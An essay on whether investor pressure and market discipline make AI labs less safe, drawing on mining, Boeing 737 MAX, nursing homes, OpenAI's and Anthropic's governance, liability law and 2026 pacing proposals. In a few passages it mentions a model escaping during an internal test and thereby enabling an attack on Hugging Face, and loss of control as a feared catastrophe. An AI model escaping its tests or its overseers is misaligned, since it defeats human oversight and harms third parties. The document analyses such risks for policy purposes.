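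Extra money makes mines safer, but a boom in demand can harm safety more than the extra money helps. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used swings in world metal prices to study American metal mines. When the price of a mine's own product rose, the mine made more money, but injuries and safety violations increased because each hour spent on safety now meant giving up metal that was worth more. When a mine received extra cash without any change in the value of its output, injuries fell.

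### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2010 the European planemaker Airbus announced a version of its A320 that used less fuel. Boeing responded by putting bigger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new plane. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing didn't mention the software in the pilots' manuals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, certified the new version, the 737 MAX, in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed less than five months later, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

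Congress's main account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which lists production pressure as the first of five themes. The investigators concluded that competition with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs, protect the schedule and avoid slowing the production line. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the new one, so Boeing had a financial reason to present the software as a minor change. The other themes included faulty technical assumptions and a culture of concealment.

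Other official investigations put less weight on the market. Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash focused on faults in the plane's design, its maintenance and the information given to the crew. The US Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to deceive the FAA and said the company's employees "chose the path of profit over candor". Boeing settled for more than $2.5 billion.

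The House report is limited as evidence because the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it and because Airbus competed in the same market without a similar disaster. Still, the contract with Southwest is unusually direct evidence. Southwest wanted to save money on training, so in this case the pressure to hide a danger came partly from a buyer.

Boeing also made a bad bargain for itself. Discounts on an order of a few hundred planes would have cost it a few hundred million dollars. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put its losses from the crashes in the billions. A company that judged the risk accurately would have paid for the training out of self-interest alone. Boeing's losses were a heavy market penalty, but the threat of that penalty couldn't deter managers who didn't expect the plane to crash.

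### What separates the good results from the bad?

Four conditions seem to matter for safety. Somebody has to notice faults before they cause a disaster, an inspector has to be able to stop unsafe work, safety has to be the profitable choice, and the company needs money it can spend without endangering its plans.

| | Nuclear plants after the sales | Nursing homes bought by private equity | 737 MAX |
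|---|---|---|---|
| Early signs of trouble | Plants report unplanned shutdowns | Patients and families struggle to judge care | Pilots didn't know about the software |
| Inspector | Can close a plant | Publishes ratings that few patients act on | FAA managers overruled their own experts |
| Is safety profitable? | Yes, because a closed plant sells nothing | Often not, because the government pays most of the bill | Not until a plane crashes |
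| Financial slack | Large operating profits | Much higher interest payments | Boeing was very profitable |

Boeing's profits show that financial slack isn't enough without the other conditions. We can't tell from three industries which condition matters most, because the nuclear plants met all four at once. The mines and airlines do help to separate the effect of money from the other causes. The case for inspectors rests more on the researchers' reasoning, such as Rose's guess about why large airlines were safe even when they earned little.

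### Do AI labs meet these conditions?

Labs find many ordinary faults quickly, as when users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days. The worst failures feared from AI, such as a model escaping human control, have never happened, so nobody can count them. It would take about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that a lab's yearly chance of causing one was no higher than 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a catastrophe at five labs would only rule out, with the same confidence, a yearly risk above about 6% per lab. Both figures assume that the risk stays the same from year to year, but the labs keep building more capable models.

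Nuclear regulators deal with a similar problem by counting small failures. AI has small failures that might serve the same purpose, such as the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A regular count of such escapes at every lab would be valuable. But while engineers understand fairly well how a small reactor failure can turn into a meltdown, nobody knows as much about how an escape from a test could turn into a catastrophe.

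AI inspectors are also new. Britain set up the first government institute for testing frontier models in November 2023, whereas America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission was about 25 years old when most of the plants changed hands. Experience seems to matter even in an agency that old. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2025) found that when inspectors' experience doubled, nuclear staff scored 0.3 percentage points higher in emergency training. That is a small change, but the paper estimated that it saved the industry about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue. An AI agency would have trouble keeping experienced people when labs can offer them shares worth millions.

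Long-established regulators aren't always independent either. The FAA had regulated aviation since 1958, yet its managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The agency had also let Boeing's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. AI labs still run most of their own safety tests, so an inspector who relies on those results would start in a similar position. Inspectors would have to be strong enough to disagree with a lab even though it knows the most about its model.

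The clearest difference from nuclear power is how labs make their money. A reactor's owner earns money from the same machine that could melt down, so a safety problem stops the income at once. A lab earns money from models it has already released, while much of the danger comes from the next one. ChatGPT kept running through both of OpenAI's training pauses. A short pause therefore costs a lab less than it costs a power plant, which is good for safety. But a lab also doesn't automatically lose sales when a training run is dangerous, so the incentive Hausman describes is much weaker.

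Most of these studies also measured harm to workers, passengers or patients, who all deal with the company. Workers can demand higher pay for a dangerous job, and passengers can choose another airline. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with substantially higher injury rates were worth about 6% less. A stranger killed in an AI-assisted attack has no such influence on the lab. The studies therefore probably make market discipline look more effective than it would be against AI's worst risks. Hausman reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear disasters, because limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent them.

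The labs differ most in financial slack. Anthropic has ample cash, while OpenAI has struggled to raise more. Judging by the airlines and factories, OpenAI should be more tempted to skimp on safety. We can't predict how much more from those industries, because OpenAI's finances are so different. Its operating loss is larger than its revenue, which is far worse than a bad year at an ordinary airline, but investors expected the losses and gave it cash to cover them.

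The evidence from mines is also a reason for caution about Anthropic. The money from its listing is like the extra cash that made mines safer, but the rapid growth in demand for its models is like a rise in the price of metal. As its sales grow, each week it delays a model release costs it more. It will also now have analysts' forecasts to meet every quarter. If it behaves like the companies Caskey and Ozel studied, it will be most tempted to release a model early when it expects to land very close to a forecast, because a few weeks of extra revenue could then decide whether it meets that forecast.

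## Do labs shielded from investors behave better?

A lab without shareholders doesn't have to meet profit forecasts or defend a share price. Some founders of AI labs have therefore tried to keep investors out, or to take their money without giving them control. Economists already had a theory of how organizations without owners behave, because many hospitals, schools and charities have none.

### What a ban on taking profits does

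A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it can't pay the surplus to the people who run it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that this ban helps when buyers can't check what they are paying for. Someone who sends money to feed people in a distant famine can't see whether the food arrives. The owner of a for-profit relief company could send less food and keep the money saved, which the law forbids a charity's managers to do.

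The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer built a model of this in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). Nonprofit managers in the model can still enjoy a surplus, for example by spending it on nicer offices, but each dollar spent this way is worth only *d* dollars to them, where *d* is less than 1. Suppose that secretly lowering quality would save *S* and trouble the owner's or manager's conscience as much as losing *G*. A for-profit owner lowers quality whenever *S* is greater than *G*, but a nonprofit manager does so only when *dS* is greater than *G*.

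Suppose skipping a safety test would save a lab $10 million, but would bother whoever runs the lab as much as losing $6 million. An owner who can keep the $10 million skips the test. If *d* is 0.4, the saving is worth only $4 million to a nonprofit manager, so the manager runs the test. Now suppose the lab could save the same $10 million by renegotiating an electricity contract, which is so tedious that either of them would give up $6 million to avoid it. The owner renegotiates the contract, but the nonprofit manager doesn't. The ban weakens the reward for saving money, whether the saving is harmful or useful.

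Nursing homes seem to fit the theory. *Quality of Care in For-Profit and Not-for-Profit Nursing Homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) reviewed 82 studies. In 40 of them, every statistically significant difference favored nonprofit homes, while in only three did every such difference favor for-profit homes. But people who care more about patients may be more likely to choose a nonprofit, so the legal form may not explain the whole difference.

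The theory fits AI labs less well because it concerns quality that matters to the buyer, and customers have little reason to pay a nonprofit extra for protecting strangers. The ban also covers only money, so if Cowen is right that lab heads mostly want to be first, it would slow them only by making it harder to pay for computers.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

Altman recalled someone warning, before the 2019 restructuring, that "not enough will happen" at a nonprofit and "too much" at a for-profit company. The compromise, as *Not for Private Gain* describes it, capped returns and let only a minority of the nonprofit's directors hold a financial stake. Those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and staff signed agreements that OpenAI's Charter came first, even if they lost everything they had put in.

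The cap could make investors more cautious, but only after enormous success. Suppose an investor put in $10 million and can receive at most $1 billion. A careful plan would return $800 million for certain, while a reckless one has a 50% chance of returning $3 billion and otherwise returns nothing. Without the cap, the reckless plan is worth $1.5 billion on average, so the investor prefers it. With the cap, it is worth only $500 million, so the investor prefers the careful plan. If all the returns were a tenth as large, the reckless plan would be worth $150 million on average and the careful one $80 million, so the investor would prefer the reckless plan even with the cap.

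### The week the board dismissed Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. The board didn't need the investors' permission, so the legal shield worked. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Within five days, the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

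Money was probably one reason for the revolt. Staff had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many were also loyal to him, and the board barely explained its decision. Whatever the staff's motives, the power to dismiss a chief executive doesn't enable a board to run a lab if all the staff leave at once.

The episode is a poor test of whether a shielded board makes a lab safer, because the directors may not have acted out of concern for safety. Gioino mentions reports that safety concerns were part of the reason. But in its March 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review, OpenAI attributed the episode to a breakdown in trust and said it was not caused by concern about product safety or the pace of development.

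Gioino describes work by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who see a wider danger in letting "mission guardians" overrule investors. Their example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts followed, several American states sold Unilever investments, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion of market value over the next few months. In 2022, Unilever overruled the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights.

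Some of that fall in value must have had other causes, since Unilever also warned in July 2021 that rising costs were squeezing its margins. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and the third is Anthropic. Fried concludes that guardians who go too far harm their own cause, because many of OpenAI's safety-minded directors and researchers are now gone. Someone who wanted stronger safeguards could instead conclude that the guardians lost at both companies because they had too little power.

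### What survived the 2025 settlement

*Not for Private Gain* argued that OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control would remove most of the 2019 safeguards. Its signers were particularly concerned about who could enforce them. A charity's directors owe a duty to the public, and a state attorney general can sue them for neglecting it. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept more of these protections than the original plan would have.

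| | 2019 to 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The nonprofit's board | The foundation, which appoints every director |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Unlimited |
| Profit and the mission | The mission always comes first | The mission comes first on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Microsoft keeps access to models through 2032 |
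| Who can enforce the public's interest | The attorneys general | The attorneys general, partly through the terms they negotiated |

A committee of the foundation can also veto decisions on safety, which on paper is a stronger shield than most companies have. But Gioino reports that nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, so a veto would require mostly the same people to overrule themselves. Fried thinks these directors are unlikely to do anything drastic soon, but worries about directors decades from now.

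The foundation also has a financial interest in the company it controls. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the settlement. It has promised to spend its wealth on good causes such as health, so even an unselfish director could be reluctant to hold back a profitable model.

Elon Musk, who helped found the nonprofit and donated to it, sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. A federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026, after former directors testified that Altman misled them. The verdict left the attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to enforce OpenAI's new structure, but it didn't change how well that structure protects the public.

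In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI's structure allows it to make decisions against shareholders' interests. This is legally true, and on safety the directors have to ignore shareholders' returns. But OpenAI still needs investors to fund its losses, and they can refuse if they dislike how the directors use that freedom. Fried predicted that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms.

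### How much power does Anthropic's trust have?

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic, explains that the company's founders thought becoming a public benefit corporation was not enough, because it would not make the directors answer to the public. But the legal form gives directors some protection. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, by Ortutay (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's bid for Twitter, which was so high that the directors had little legal choice but to accept it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered how the sale would affect public debate.

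Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. One seat was empty at the time of the listing. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the other four belonged to these people:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust
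- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of its four trustees became known for work in AI safety. They may be good at noticing when executives are fooling themselves, but they would need help judging whether a test for dangerous behavior works.

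NPR reported that the trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to Ortutay, the trust nominates the fourth but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. Most listed companies have to fill such a committee with independent directors, but stock exchange rules exempt Anthropic because the trust controls its board.

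If Dario Amodei wanted to release a model and the trustees wanted three more months of tests, the trustees couldn't order a delay. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees could replace three directors with people who would vote to wait, but the founders could fill three other seats with people who would vote to release. The seventh director would then decide, and the trustees can't replace that director without the founders' help.

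*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the trust also has a direct power over Anthropic's risk report. Both the board and the trust must approve the report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals already posing similar risks. This covers the excuse that a lab under competitive pressure is most likely to use. But the requirement comes from Anthropic's own safety policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

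### Who can abolish the trust?

The rules on whether shareholders can override the trustees have changed, and accounts of the current rules differ. In the design that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time. Fried liked this "kill switch" because trustees who could lose their power would avoid provoking investors. Someone who created the trust to resist investors might dislike it for the same reason.

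NPR reports that after the listing, abolishing the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz, who went through the filing in detail, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The difference matters because a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If that share counted toward the majority, seven founders who agreed would already have enough votes, and the second condition would add nothing. Anthropic also created a class of shares for employees who aren't founders, which gives them no profits and a vote only on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz's reading would make sense if abolishing the trust were one of those matters. On either account, outside investors can't abolish the trust against the founders' wishes, and on NPR's,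 a single founder can block its abolition.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay an advanced model, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralize their powers. Employees would have a strong motive if a delay threatened the value of their shares. The founders have even more at stake, since they each hold shares worth more than $20 billion. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but that still leaves each with over $4 billion. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, a founder would personally lose about $400 million, and the causes they support would lose $1.6 billion, which a generous founder might find harder to accept.

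### What the listing changed

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from outside shareholders. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The founders keep their majority even if they give away nearly all their other shares, and lose it only after the group that holds the special share has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

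The money Anthropic raised is a second shield from investors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the listing and the private sale brought in nearly $120 billion, including the extra shares that the banks could sell, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of it. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, so Anthropic could pay that year's bills from the proceeds alone, though it would still have salaries and other costs to cover.

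Google and the chipmaker AMD had already promised part of that money. Google paid about $10 billion and AMD paid $2.5 billion, and these payments reduced what they were due to provide later. The seven buyers in the private sale, most of which sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, got non-voting shares. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%, also in non-voting shares.

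Suppliers can still pressure a lab through their contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A revenue target makes a delay more expensive, though it doesn't forbid one, and trustees have no vote on the target. Zinner adds that a supplier with such rights may not have used them.

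On the day of the listing, Amodei answered the critics by promising that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. Anthropic's filing to investors was more guarded. Mowshowitz took it to mean that the company would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can help improve itself. Both positions could be sincere if Amodei was talking about pausing over a specific danger and the filing was about going slower in general. But investors can sue a company over misleading statements in its filing, so the filing is probably the better guide to what Anthropic expects to do.

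### Rich parents, patient investors, donors and states

Google bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014 and funded it through years of losses, including more than £470 million in each of 2018 and 2019. It also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Google's money paid for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind put the predictions online for free, and two of its researchers shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024. No customer had asked for AlphaFold, and a lab that had to cover its own costs might never have built it.

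DeepMind's protection lasted only as long as Google wanted it to. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned down DeepMind's request for more independence. Google had held back its chatbot, LaMDA, partly to protect its reputation, but it announced a public version within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. It soon merged DeepMind with its other main AI group to compete with OpenAI. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was delaying research papers that might help rivals. Google was highly profitable throughout, so competition must have caused the change, not a shortage of money.

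Safe Superintelligence depends on investors who have agreed to wait for a return. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, co-founded it in 2024 and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion. It has no customers to lose, but its investors expect to make money eventually, and until then they have little to judge it by except signs of progress. Rivals can also hire away its staff, as Meta did with one of its co-founders in 2025. Gioino notes that Sutskever did not give his own company guardians like OpenAI's.

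Nonprofit labs avoid investors altogether but can't afford to train frontier models. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for a five-year project to build open models for scientists, or about $30 million a year. OpenAI spent around 160 times that annual amount on research computing in 2024. Nonprofits can do valuable safety research on smaller models, but without training the most capable models, they can't decide how fast those models arrive.

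A government could afford to fund AGI labs without investors. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI, which would probably make the race with China worse. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single international lab, with a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. This would remove the race as well as the profit motive, but only if every capable country joined and obeyed the ban.

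State projects also have schedules to keep. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after engineers at a contractor had advised against flying in the cold, and all seven people on board died. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA, which had flown nine missions in 1985, was trying to reach 24 a year by 1990. NASA had no shareholders, but it had promised Congress a shuttle that flew often and cheaply.

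| Kind of lab | Who pays | Who can stop it | What pressure remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers, investors, suppliers | The foundation's safety committee, or a court | Raising money, staff who hold shares, rivals |
| Anthropic | Customers, shareholders, suppliers | A majority of its board | The share price, staff and founders' wealth, revenue targets, rivals |
| DeepMind | Google's other businesses | Google's executives | Google's need to defend its products |
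| Safe Superintelligence | Investors | Its leaders, or investors who refuse to add money | The next funding round, rivals hiring its staff |
| Nonprofit lab | Donors and grants | Its board or its donors | Donors' wishes, lack of computing power |
| National project | Taxpayers | The government | Rival countries, the military, political deadlines |
| International project | Member governments | Members acting together | Disputes, and the risk that a member leaves |

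### Do the shielded labs have better records?

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, graded labs on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. The two labs with mission guardians got the highest grades. xAI had given up its benefit corporation status the year before.

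This is weak evidence that shields work. People who worry about AI are more likely to give a lab a trust or a nonprofit parent, and they would probably have run more safety tests anyway. Labs also score higher on the index for publishing their policies. The best grade was only a C+, so even if the shields helped, they didn't help enough to satisfy the graders.

OpenAI's history allows a rough comparison. In February 2019, while it was still purely a nonprofit, it withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear that people would use it to write fake news, and then released it in stages over nine months. By 2025 it was giving testers days to assess far more powerful models. But in 2019 OpenAI had nothing to sell, and no rival had a popular chatbot. Investors and competition both arrived between the two episodes, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

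### Does a shield remove accountability too?

Fried objected that Ben & Jerry's directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it cost Unilever. A lab shielded from investors might likewise answer to no one. To hold a lab accountable, somebody outside it has to be able to find out what it did and penalize the people responsible. Shareholders can do both when managers waste money.

In the 1980s, many American states made it harder for an outsider to buy a company against its managers' wishes. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, 2003) found that the protected managers paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and that their companies became less productive. That is bad for an ordinary company, but someone who thinks AGI is coming too fast might welcome a similar slowdown at an AI lab. But the heads of AI labs don't seem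 to want a quiet life, and an ambitious manager who answers to no one could just as easily build faster.

Companies may also lose little efficiency when founders hold the power. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that listed after 1980. Those with more than one class of shares, which usually leaves founders in control, beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class did slightly worse. Founders of the most promising companies can demand more control, so founder control may not have caused the better returns.

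Shielded organizations that harm outsiders are more worrying. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental laws more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. A fine hurts a private company's owners, but a city can pass it on to taxpayers, and its officials can lobby the regulator. Turning a lab into a public agency could therefore make it harder to regulate.

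Anthropic's listing took most of the voting power away from outside shareholders but gave them much more information. The public knows about Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments because the company had to disclose them to sell shares. Gadinis expects this openness to be as powerful as the trust, since investors will keep asking questions. Safe Superintelligence, which is private and has no products, has to tell the public almost nothing.

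Information is less useful to people who can't act on it. Sharma found that outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars at Anthropic's size. Members of the public can't sue at all. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the law professor Ann Lipton, who said that the trust and the founders hold the real power, so "you either trust" them to balance society's interests or you don't. OpenAI's structure is better in one respect, because elected officials, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, can enforce it.

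Anthropic's protection from investors has removed some accountability to shareholders, mostly over money, without making the company accountable to the public on safety. The public has lost less than the shareholders have, because ordinary shareholders were never likely to demand more safety tests on behalf of strangers. The trustees could give the public some accountability by publishing how they voted whenever Anthropic asked them to approve a risk report, so that outsiders would at least know whether they had ever refused.

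## Which rules would make market discipline cover the largest risks?

Liability law can turn harm to strangers into a cost for the company that caused it. A pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes can sue the manufacturer without being its customer, so the manufacturer has a financial reason to fix the brakes. The largest risks from AI are harder to cover this way, because no lab has enough money to pay for the damage.

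### What if a lab can't pay for the damage?

The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The threat of damages only partly deters a company that is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the lab can't lose more than it's worth, so it expects to pay only $10 billion. If it could remove the risk by spending $30 billion, the public would gain far more than that, but the lab would be $20 billion worse off.

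The lab also gains nothing by making the disaster smaller. Emergency controls that cut the harm from $10 trillion to $5 trillion would save the public $50 billion on average, but the lab would go bankrupt either way.

Even $1 trillion is an optimistic estimate of what victims could collect, because most of a lab's market value reflects expected future profits, and much of that value would vanish after a disaster. In the two-lab game, two careful labs stayed careful once each had more than 137.5 to lose, but damages cannot raise a lab's losses beyond what it has.

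Victims also have to prove their case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that labs should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety regulations shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. Under that standard, a lab that took every reasonable precaution would owe nothing even if its model caused a disaster. Strict liability would make the lab pay in that case too, which would give it a reason to consider whether to build the model at all. Under either standard, though, victims can't collect money the lab doesn't have. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability needs regulation alongside it.

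### Insurance, reserves and licenses

If the law made the $1 trillion lab insure itself against the full $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $100 billion. Removing the risk for $30 billion would then save the lab a net $70 billion. This works only if the insurer can see how careful the lab is. If it can't, it will charge careful and careless labs the same, and an insured lab will have even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one.

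Insurers can be judgment-proof too. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024. They also need that money for hurricanes and earthquakes, so insurance could probably cover tens of billions of dollars of AI damage, but nowhere near $10 trillion.

Mandatory reserves would make a lab set aside money that only victims could claim. They would help most when a lab has few assets or puts its riskiest work in a small subsidiary. A lab with $20 billion that faces a 1% chance of disaster expects to lose $200 million, but if it had to raise a $200 billion reserve first, it would expect to lose at least $2 billion. But few companies could raise $200 billion, so the requirement would also keep out most new competitors.

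American nuclear power combines insurance with a shared fund. Each plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident at any plant causes more damage than that, every owner has to pay up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give Anthropic and OpenAI a financial reason to worry about each other's safety tests. But the nuclear law also caps what the owners owe at roughly that $16 billion, and Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at roughly ten times as much.

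Licensing makes a company get permission before it does something dangerous, so its effect doesn't depend on how much the company could pay afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. He thought liability works better when the company knows more about the risk than the regulator does. AI labs fit both descriptions, which is a reason to use both regulation and liability.

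None of this can compensate anyone if a catastrophe kills everybody or leaves no working courts. An insurer has no reason to charge for that risk, since it would never have to pay a claim. Requiring a license could prevent the catastrophe, but if the regulator wrongly granted it, nobody could correct the mistake.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed charging labs for such risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would add punitive damages when a lab caused a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. Suppose a careless practice causes 100 accidents of $50 million each for every catastrophe of $10 trillion. Dividing the $10 trillion among the 100 accidents gives $100 billion each, which a lab worth $1 trillion could pay. But nobody knows the ratio of accidents to catastrophes. The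 damages in this example would also be 2,000 times the actual harm, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the harm would be constitutional. Congress would probably have to create a fine or a tax instead.

### Amodei's evaluators and speed limits

The main proposals of 2026 try to prevent harm. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared frontier models to airplanes, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. Under the proposal, outside testers would check every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

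Amodei's September plan added evaluators who would work inside each lab and check that it followed its own safety rules. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. He also admitted that Anthropic's risk reports leave the company "choosing what to include and omit", which Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, considers the essay's most revealing line. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators will come from several organizations and have about the same access as the company's internal risk teams. They will track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee Anthropic's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

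The plan's other two steps were for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and for their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned parts of the plan into five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes them:

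- Labs would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier lab.
- A lab would wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- A lab could not pass certain levels of capability until its safety and security had improved to match.

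The principles would bind only companies at or near the frontier. They would cover dangers customers never see, such as the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A lab that failed a test could lose a release or a training run, which would hurt even one that couldn't pay damages.

Anthropic has started following some of these principles voluntarily. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial in a race" where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident had prompted it.

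These steps bind only Anthropic, and Amodei calls them experiments. If Anthropic went back on one, it would lose some of its reputation but face no automatic penalty.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed their own limits. Their two principles, quoted in Downes's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that labs should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes thinks this amounts to no limits at all. That seems too harsh if someone can stop a lab from passing a threshold, but Altman and Brockman named no outside verifier, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points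 out.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Labs usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open math problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

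Publishing these figures helps OpenAI's competitors judge its progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Perplexity also has an advantage over counting computing power, because it captures improvements that let a lab achieve more with the same computers.

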